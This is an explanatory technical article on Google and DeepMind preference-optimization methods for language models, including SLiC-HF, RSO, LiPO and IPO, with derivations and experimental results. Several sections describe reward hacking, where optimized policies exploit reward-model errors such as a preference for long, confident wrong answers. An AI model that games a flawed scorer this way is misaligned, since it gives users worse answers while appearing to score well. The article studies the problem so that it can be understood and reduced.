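# Google and DeepMind research on preference optimization, from SLiC-HF to BOND

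## What is preference optimization, and what was Google trying to improve?

Preference optimization trains a language model to behave more as people prefer, using judgements about which of two or more answers is better. Before this step, a developer pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, then trains it to imitate good answers to requests. The best-known version of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to summarization in 2020 and to general instruction-following in 2022.

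Between May 2023 and September 2024, researchers at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind published several methods meant to make this last stage less resource-intensive, more stable or harder to game. Google also releases the commercial Gemini models and the Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. A paper that proposes a method, even one that reports good results, does not establish that Google trained those models with it.

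### From demonstrations to a reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a recipe that most later work starts from. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of an answer, called its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

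Imitation is limited because somebody has to write the ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. So Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors rank between four and nine model answers at a time for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons, but these labels are noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

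A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that gives a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. The link between scores and human choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

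Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it. A family of later methods relies on this property.

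As an example for what follows, suppose the SFT model can give four answers to the prompt "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey?"

| Answer | Probability under the SFT model | Reward-model score | Best probability when β = 1 | Final figure correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "2 hours 35 minutes." | 40% | 1 | 19.7% | Yes |
| B: the same figure, with brief working | 30% | 2 | 40.2% | Yes |
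| C: a long, confident explanation ending in "3 hours 35 minutes" | 10% | 3 | 36.4% | No |
| D: "I'm not sure." | 20% | 0 | 3.6% | No |

The reward model is wrong about C, perhaps because long and fluent answers won many of the comparisons in its training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found errors of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when they tested a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on edits that improved a summary while shortening it. The model scored the edited summary higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

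### Reinforcement learning and its best solution

In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from it: it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training.

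This objective has an exact solution. Rearranging the terms shows that it equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In words: take the reference probability of each answer, multiply it by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, and rescale. The fourth column of the table does this for $\beta = 1$, and the wrong answer C climbs from 10% to 36%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it would reach 67%, and at $\beta = 5$ only 14%. The penalty limits the damage from a scoring error without correcting it.

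With four possible answers, the optimum can be worked out on a pocket calculator. A real model has an astronomical number of possible answers, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, and developers approach the optimum by sampling. Both OpenAI papers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO divides each sampled token's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that produced it. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive for any single update to push the ratio outside that band. PPO also needs an estimate of how well a half-written answer is likely to turn out, which comes from a separate value network trained alongside the policy.

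REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is simpler than PPO and needs no value network. It raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, which can be simply the average reward of the other answers in the batch. In *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state that REINFORCE with such a baseline has outperformed PPO, citing *Back to Basics* (2024) among others. An advantage in efficiency that the Google papers measure against PPO is therefore not always an advantage over reinforcement learning in general.

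### Skipping the reward model

In May 2023, the same month as the first of the Google methods, a group at Stanford found a way to use the exact solution directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

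$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In the train example, the optimal policy's log-ratios for answers B and A are log(40.2/30) and log(19.7/40). Their difference is 1.0, which equals the gap between the two scores because $Z$ cancels. Each step of DPO training raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. They tested models with up to 6 billion parameters.

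DPO in this form is an offline method, which means it learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons. RLHF with PPO or REINFORCE is online, because the policy produces new answers during training and learns from their scores. On-policy data consists of answers sampled from the model being trained. Comparisons that labellers made earlier between another model's answers are off-policy. They are easy to reuse, but their answers may be very different from what the new model would write.

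### Best-of-N sampling and reward hacking

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If four draws on the train question produced A, B, C and D, the procedure would return C. Four random draws include C about 34% of the time, and sixteen include it about 81% of the time. If the reward model is faulty, a larger N also makes the procedure more likely to find answers that the model wrongly scores highly.

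This is generally called reward hacking, where the score rises because of the reward model's errors and real quality doesn't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in an artificial setting where the true score was known. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to fit and validate smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed $d(a - b\,d)$ under best-of-N and $d(a - b \log d)$ under reinforcement learning. The best-of-N curve therefore peaks at $d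 = a/2b$, and optimization beyond that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000 and then checked it at N up to 60,000, which makes it much more convincing than a formula that was only fitted to existing data.

In the same experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Removing the explicit reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-style methods when quality is measured by win rate (the share of side-by-side comparisons a model wins). GPT-4 judged those comparisons and is itself an imperfect proxy,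 so the shape of the curve is better supported than the exact location of its peak. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the effect with human judges, whose preferences became anti-correlated with the reward model's scores under heavy optimization.

Some tasks don't need a learned scorer because their answers can be checked, for instance by running tests on a program or matching a known solution. A reward that comes from such a check is called verifiable. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, but the train question can. A checker would give 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would put 86% of its probability on the correct answers and under 5% on C.

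### The costs Google's papers set out to reduce

Memory is the easiest of PPO's demands to measure. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, the earliest of the Google papers, compared their method with the PPO setup of Stiennon and colleagues, which keeps a policy, a value network, a reward model and the reference policy in memory during training. All four are the same size, so a policy with $p$ parameters requires memory for $4p$, or nearly 27 billion for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. The multiple can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, which brings the total closer to twice the policy's size than to four times. REINFORCE would also eliminate the value network.

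Sampling during training is slow. The PPO run that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison generated about a million summaries in batches of 512, and each batch had to wait for the policy to be updated on the previous one. Stiennon and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took roughly 320 GPU-days. Their human labels were expensive too. The training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time, plus much of the researchers' own time to maintain quality, and they released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons for a single task. Another team could spend much less if it could reuse such labels for a different model or have a language model produce them instead (AI feedback).

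Exploitable reward models also limit how much optimization is worth doing. Best-of-N sampling lets a developer skip the training run, but every user request then requires generating and scoring N answers, so inference takes about N times as much compute for as long as the model is in service.

Another criticism of reward models is that they assume each response can be given a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of such scores can reproduce their choices.

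Each of the Google methods addresses some of these problems. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes the self-training method ReST, Nash learning and online AI feedback (OAIF) as online methods, and identity preference optimization (IPO) as an offline one. The other names in the table are RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback); WARM and WARP, which average the weights of several models; and SCoRe, the 2024 work on self-correction. The dates are those of the first public preprints.

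| Date | Method | Authors | Team | Main cost or problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | SLiC-HF | Zhao and colleagues | Google DeepMind, Google Research | Memory, and sampling inside the training loop |
| August 2023 | ReST | Gulcehre and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Constant sampling during online training |
| September 2023 | RLAIF | Lee and colleagues | Google | Human labels |
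| October 2023 | IPO | Azar and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Overfitting that follows from the Bradley-Terry assumption |
| December 2023 | Nash learning | Munos and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Preferences that no single score can represent |
| January 2024 | WARM | Ramé and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Exploitable reward models |
| February 2024 | OAIF | Guo and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Fixed, off-policy comparison data |
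| June 2024 | WARP | Ramé and colleagues | Google DeepMind | The trade-off between reward and drift from the reference policy |
| July 2024 | BOND | Sessa and colleagues | Google DeepMind | The N-fold inference cost of best-of-N |
| September 2024 | SCoRe | Kumar and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Reliance on outside supervision to teach a model to correct itself |

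## Can a ranking loss replace reinforcement learning?

SLiC-HF, the earliest method in the table, keeps the human comparisons of RLHF but drops the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy with a ranking loss that raises the sequence likelihood of preferred answers until it exceeds that of rejected ones. The policy generates no text during training, and the method needs no value network. The idea came from earlier Google work on a different problem.

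### Calibrating sequence likelihoods

A language model's most probable output is often not its best one. Fine-tuning usually shows the model a single reference text for each input, so it doesn't directly train the model to rank several plausible outputs. As a result, quality can fall when developers search more candidates for the most probable text. Developers had been compensating for this by correcting for length and blocking repeated phrases.

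In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) added a training stage after fine-tuning called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training input. A similarity measure computed from the model's own internal representations compares each candidate with the reference text. Further training then makes the more similar candidates more likely than the less similar ones.

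They tried four losses on a summarization model with about 500 million parameters. A loss that uses only the order of two candidates improved the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, by 4.3%. A loss that maximizes expected similarity, the closest of the four to reinforcement learning, improved it by 3.5%. After calibration, quality kept rising as the search widened, and the patches became unnecessary. All these scores measure resemblance to a reference, though, and the reference summaries in common datasets often come from web pages and aren't especially good.

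SLiC-HF replaces similarity with human preference. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}} \mid x)$$

The part inside the maximum is a hinge loss, and $\delta$ is the margin by which the preferred summary's log-likelihood must exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the policy gives the preferred summary a log-likelihood of −42 and the rejected one −41.5, with $\delta = 1$. The rejected summary is about 1.6 times as likely as the preferred one, and the hinge is $1 + 42 - 41.5 = 1.5$. Training raises the preferred summary's log-likelihood and lowers the other's until the preferred summary leads by 1, which makes it 2.7 times as likely. The hinge is then zero, and the pair no longer contributes to this loss. *Towards Understanding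 Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimates how much each pair influences training, and it accordingly assigns zero influence to pairs that already meet the margin.

The last term of the loss is cross-entropy on a target text $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, weighted by $\lambda$. The target can be the reference summary or the best-ranked candidate. The term has the same purpose as RLHF's KL penalty but doesn't need a second copy of the SFT model in memory.

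DPO's loss never reaches zero, and it measures likelihoods relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy also assigns the two summaries log-likelihoods of −42 and −41.5, as it would at the start of training, DPO's loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69. When the trained policy's log-likelihoods have moved to −41.25 and −42.25, the hinge loss is zero, but with $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's loss has fallen only to 0.62, and training continues to widen the gap.

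The reference policy makes a bigger difference when the answers have different lengths, because every extra token lowers an answer's log-likelihood. A good long summary might start with a log-likelihood of −60 and a bad short one with −30. The hinge loss for this pair is 31, and it stays positive at least until the long summary becomes more probable than the short one. DPO's loss for the same pair starts at 0.69 again, because it depends only on how the log-likelihoods have changed since SFT.

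### Where the pairs come from

The direct variant of SLiC-HF trains on the human comparisons unchanged. It is almost as simple as fine-tuning, but its data are off-policy, since other models wrote the answers.

In the sample-and-rank variant, the SFT model writes eight new summaries of each training post, and a model trained on the human comparisons ranks them in a knockout tournament. The tournament has seven matches, each of which provides one training pair. Because all the summaries come from a fixed model, a developer can generate and rank them for the whole dataset in parallel before training starts.

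Dropping reinforcement learning does not correct the ranker's errors. For the train question from the previous section, the tournament might match answer A with B and C with D. A ranker that overrates long, confident answers would send B and C to the final and make C the winner. The training pairs would then be B over A, C over D and C over B, and the last pair would make C, a wrong answer, more likely at the expense of B, a right one.

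Zhao and colleagues compared two kinds of ranker, both built on the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, an openly available Google language model. Their reward model takes one summary and scores it by the probability of the word "Good". Their ranking model takes two summaries together and outputs "A" or "B". The ranking model matched the human choice in 73.23% of held-out comparisons and the reward model in 71.34%. The gap is small, but it is consistent with the human labels also being comparisons.

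### The summarization experiments

The experiments tested summarization of Reddit posts, a task known as TL;DR. The data were Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons of summaries, plus 117,000 posts with reference summaries for SFT. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. In the table, the win rate is the share of summaries that the ranking model ranked above the human-written reference.

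| Training | Average words | Win rate against reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| More SFT on human-preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| More SFT on the best of 8 samples, chosen by reward model | 27.7 | 63.2% |
| More SFT on the best of 8 samples, chosen by ranking model | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
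| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

(The sample-and-rank rows use reference summaries as the cross-entropy target. Using the best-ranked samples instead changed the win rate by about a point.)

Learning from rejected answers as well as preferred ones clearly helped. With samples from the same SFT model, imitating the best ones won 65% of comparisons, and the ranking loss won 86%. The ranking model's advantage over the reward model is less certain, because the ranking model also evaluated the results and may favour a policy trained on its rankings. Increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters raised SLiC-HF's win rate to 96.1%, whereas increasing the number of samples per post from 8 to 64 added only 0.2 points.

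The direct variant is meant to work without a ranking model, but Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose the checkpoint that scored 82.9%. The variant's summaries kept getting longer throughout training, which they suspected was caused by the other models' answers in the dataset.

Human judges confirmed the main result. On 100 posts, with three raters each, they chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time and the human reference 13%. They chose summaries from the SFT model and from the model fine-tuned on its best samples 5% of the time each. SLiC-HF produced the longest model-written summaries, but they kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

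### Was the comparison with PPO fair?

Zhao and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from their own 770-million-parameter models with stored summaries from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter models. They used the stored summaries instead of running PPO, which they considered hard to implement and tune correctly.

| Google model | OpenAI model | Preferred Google's | Preferred OpenAI's | Average words | Significant? |
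|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% | 44% | 23.7 and 24.6 | No |
| SLiC-HF with reward model | PPO | 56% | 44% | 38.4 and 33.0 | No |
| SLiC-HF with ranking model | PPO | 66% | 34% | 36.9 and 33.0 | Yes |

Before any preference training, Google's SFT model beat the SFT model used for PPO by 56% to 44%. SLiC-HF with the reward model then beat PPO by the same margin. Neither result is statistically significant, but taken at face value, they suggest that the two kinds of preference training added about the same amount.

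The 66% win rate is significant, but factors other than the loss could explain it. Google's ranker had 11 billion parameters and OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two as similarly accurate. T5 also has a different architecture from OpenAI's models. The SLiC-HF summaries were about 12% longer than PPO's, and Zhao and colleagues found that the two methods had similar win rates among summaries of similar length.

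Isolating the effect of the loss would require training with PPO and SLiC-HF from the same SFT model, using the same ranker. This experiment supports the more modest but still useful claim that, on one summarization task, a much smaller model with a much simpler training procedure produced summaries that people liked at least as much as the larger model's. The full procedure needs somewhat more computing resources than the training stage alone suggests. Smaller rankers did not train reliably in this setup, so the 770-million-parameter policy needed a ranker 14 times its size, though not during its own training.

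### RSO: drawing pairs from the optimal policy

Sample-and-rank draws all its answers from the SFT model, which the policy is meant to improve on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that preference pairs used to estimate the optimal policy $\pi^*$ should come from $\pi^*$ itself. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, can produce samples from it by discarding some of the SFT model's answers.

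Their method, RSO, works as follows for each prompt:

1. The SFT model writes 64 candidates.
2. The pairwise ranker compares each candidate with one randomly chosen baseline answer. If it gives the candidate a probability $\rho$ of winning, the candidate's score is $r = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$.
3. The algorithm accepts each candidate with probability $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among those remaining. It removes accepted candidates, recalculates the maximum and repeats until it has eight.
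4. The ranker labels pairs made from the eight, and the policy trains on them with a ranking loss.

The train example shows why this works. With $\beta = 1$, the acceptance probabilities for C, B, A and D are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. The SFT model writes C only 10% of the time and B 30%, so the accepted answers are 36% C, 40% B, 20% A and 4% D. These are the optimal probabilities from the previous section's table. In practice RSO only approximates them, because it picks eight different answers from a finite pool. When $\beta$ is very large, RSO accepts everything, which is the same as sampling from the SFT model, and when $\beta$ is near zero, it keeps only the top scorers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues got their best results at 0.5.

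They also changed the hinge. Their normalized version uses $\log \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ where SLiC-HF uses $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, so it measures likelihood relative to the SFT model, as DPO does. They dropped the cross-entropy term after finding that it made no significant difference. This left three losses and three sources of pairs, and they tested every combination with a 770-million-parameter policy, on TL;DR and on dialogues in which Anthropic had collected judgements of helpfulness. PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, compared the outputs with reference texts:

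| Task and loss | Human-labelled pairs | Ranked SFT samples | Ranked RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO loss | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| TL;DR, plain hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| TL;DR, normalized hinge | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Dialogue, DPO loss | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, plain hinge | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Dialogue, normalized hinge | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

The source of the pairs mattered most on the dialogues, where ranked SFT samples beat human-labelled pairs by 13 to 16 points with every loss. RSO added less, between 1.4 and 2.8 points across the two tasks. Some of that gain comes from having more candidates, since a full tournament among all 64 SFT samples reached 71.1% on TL;DR, less than a point behind RSO. Differences this small are hard to interpret because the paper reports both 69.0% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same SFT-sampling setup,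 with the same reward-model score.

Among the losses, the plain hinge came last in every column, and normalizing it closed most of the gap to DPO. The plain hinge also showed signs of reward hacking. With RSO samples on TL;DR, it had the highest win rate (93.4%) under the ranker used to guide training but the lowest under PaLM 2-L. It also scored highest under a separate "gold" reward model, but that model was trained on the same human data and may have shared the ranker's errors.

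The preference for RSO was clearer among human raters than in PaLM 2-L's ratings. The human raters compared TL;DR summaries from three policies trained with the DPO loss. They chose the RSO policy's summary 48% of the time, that of the policy trained on human-labelled pairs 21%, and that of the policy trained on ranked SFT samples 10%. They therefore ranked SFT sampling below training on human-labelled pairs for this task, while PaLM 2-L's ratings had put it slightly ahead. The normalized hinge loss gave almost the same shares as the DPO loss, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues drew no conclusion about which loss is better.

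Sampling and ranking added little training time, under 10% of the total. But the paper has no reinforcement learning baseline, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues say they lacked the expertise to run one. RSO is evidence about how to improve ranking losses, but it doesn't test whether they can match PPO.

### LiPO: ranking whole lists

When a ranker scores eight answers, the scores give both the winner of each pair and an estimate of the margin. Pairwise losses don't use the margin, so they treat three answers with quality scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same way as three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a method from web search, where engineers have long trained systems to order whole lists of documents.

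Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, starts with $K$ answers from the SFT policy. The ranker compares all of them with one another, and the average winning probability of answer $i$ becomes its label $\psi_i$, between 0 and 1. The policy's own score for the answer is DPO's log-ratio, $s_i = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_i)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i))$. The loss adds up DPO's loss over all the pairs in the list, each with a weight:

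$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the answer's current position when the list is sorted by the policy's scores. The factor with the labels gives more weight to pairs that differ a lot in quality. For the pair formed by the top and bottom answers, it is 0.98 in the first list above and 0.02 in the second, a ratio of about 50. The factor with the positions gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, just as a search engine's first result matters more than its thirtieth.

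With lists of eight and a 770-million-parameter policy, PaLM 2-L's win rates against the reference were:

| Loss | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized hinge, all pairs | 67.2% ± 1.2 | 42.1% ± 1.0 |
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% ± 1.2 | 44.8% ± 1.0 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% ± 1.1 | 47.9% ± 1.0 |

LiPO-λ's advantage on the dialogues is well outside the 95% confidence intervals. On TL;DR the intervals overlap, but in a three-way comparison that included another listwise loss, human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary 40% of the time and DPO's 19%. LiPO-λ was also the only loss whose results improved reliably as the lists grew longer.

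Liu, Qin and colleagues repeated the test on lists that people had ranked, with no reward model, and LiPO-λ beat DPO by 27.1% to 25.5%. That test had only 155 prompts, so the difference is two or three prompts. The number of comparisons the method makes also rises with the square of the list's length. Like RSO, LiPO-λ learns offline, and the experiments compare it only with other ranking losses.

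### What later comparisons found

Later work uses the name "SLiC-HF" for more than one loss, so readers have to check which one the researchers used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents SLiC-HF as a hinge on log-ratios to a reference model, with no cross-entropy term. This is the normalized hinge from the RSO paper, available in the training library TRL by setting the loss type to "hinge". *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead lists SLiC as a baseline with a margin and a cross-entropy weight to tune, as in the original.

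*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the plain hinge with a cross-entropy term on newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It also tested its own hinge, also called RePO, which uses no reference model and divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the answer. The figures are win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction-following.

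| Starting model | SFT | SLiC-HF | DPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 26.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs ranked by a stronger reward model | 24.0% | 33.9% | 48.2% | 57.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0% | 24.1% | 20.3% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 70.4% | 73.6% |

SLiC-HF scored below DPO in three of the four settings, twice by more than 13 points. The hinge doesn't seem to be the reason, because RePO also uses one and beat DPO in all four. Wu and colleagues also tried a hinge on DPO's log-ratios, and this beat ordinary DPO by 2.1 points with Llama 3 and 3.4 with Gemma 2. As in the RSO experiments, a hinge on raw log-likelihoods did badly, but it did much better once something corrected for the answers' lengths or their starting probabilities. Wu and colleagues were promoting their own method, though they report tuning every baseline thoroughly.

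Wu and colleagues also found that it helps for the hinge to drop pairs once they meet the margin. During one RePO run, the share of dropped pairs rose from 48% to 58%, and the policy still reached its best performance. Setting the margin too high kept nearly all the pairs active and made the results worse, which they attribute to over-optimization.

Because DPO measures against a reference policy, its loss can be low even when the rejected answer is still far more probable than the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smoothed hinge whose margin is the reference policy's gap between the two answers, so the margin is negative if the reference policy favoured the rejected answer. In the earlier example with log-likelihoods of −60 and −30, a policy that had narrowed the gap from 30 to 10 would have a DPO loss of only 0.13 at $\beta = 0.1$, while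 still giving the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one. SLiC-HF's fixed margin would still penalise that gap, although such a gap may be harmless when the rejected answer is merely shorter.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) notes that the GPO framework treats the hinge loss and DPO's loss as members of one family. The choice of loss within such a family may not matter much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five times each with different random seeds, and found that none significantly outperformed the original after correcting for the number of comparisons. It estimates that the loss function changes results by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for the broader training approach and fifty for model size. With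 five runs per variant and such a strict test, the study could easily have missed a real difference of one point. Its accuracy comparisons also centre on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, so they don't rule out larger differences in open-ended writing, where Wu and colleagues found them.

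## What if preferences do not reduce to a single score?

DPO and most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score per answer can explain people's choices. From October 2023, a group at Google DeepMind published several mostly theoretical papers about what happens when this assumption fails, or when there is too little data to estimate the scores. Their IPO method changes the loss so that the penalty for drifting from the reference policy keeps working, and their Nash learning method does not use a score per answer.

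### IPO and answers that always win

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, began with an objective general enough to include both RLHF and DPO. They named it ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y')\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

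Here $y$ is sampled from the policy being trained, and $y'$ is sampled from $\mu$, the policy that generated the dataset's answers. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $p(y \succ y')$, and $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the first term equals the expected reward plus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

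This function is a problem because it has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 91%. At 100% the function's value is infinite and no finite $\beta$ can outweigh it, so the best policy never gives the losing answer, however far that takes it from the reference policy.

People rarely all prefer the same response, but preference datasets often hide their disagreement. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that datasets commonly record only two responses per prompt. If that pair has a single label, the preferred response has a recorded win rate of 100%, even if one person in five would have chosen the other.

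Azar and colleagues' solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(q) = q$, which can't exceed 1. They showed that a policy can then learn directly from comparisons by minimizing a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

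The part before $1/2\beta$ is the same difference of log-ratios that DPO uses. DPO rewards any increase in this difference, whereas IPO gives it a finite target of $1/2\beta$. The derivation uses each comparison in both orders. The target is $1/\beta$ with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, so the best compromise is halfway between them.

Suppose there are only two answers, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the preferred answer when people prefer it 80% or 100% of the time.

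| β | DPO, 80% preference | DPO, 100% preference | IPO, 80% preference | IPO, 100% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 100% | 51.5% | 52.5% |

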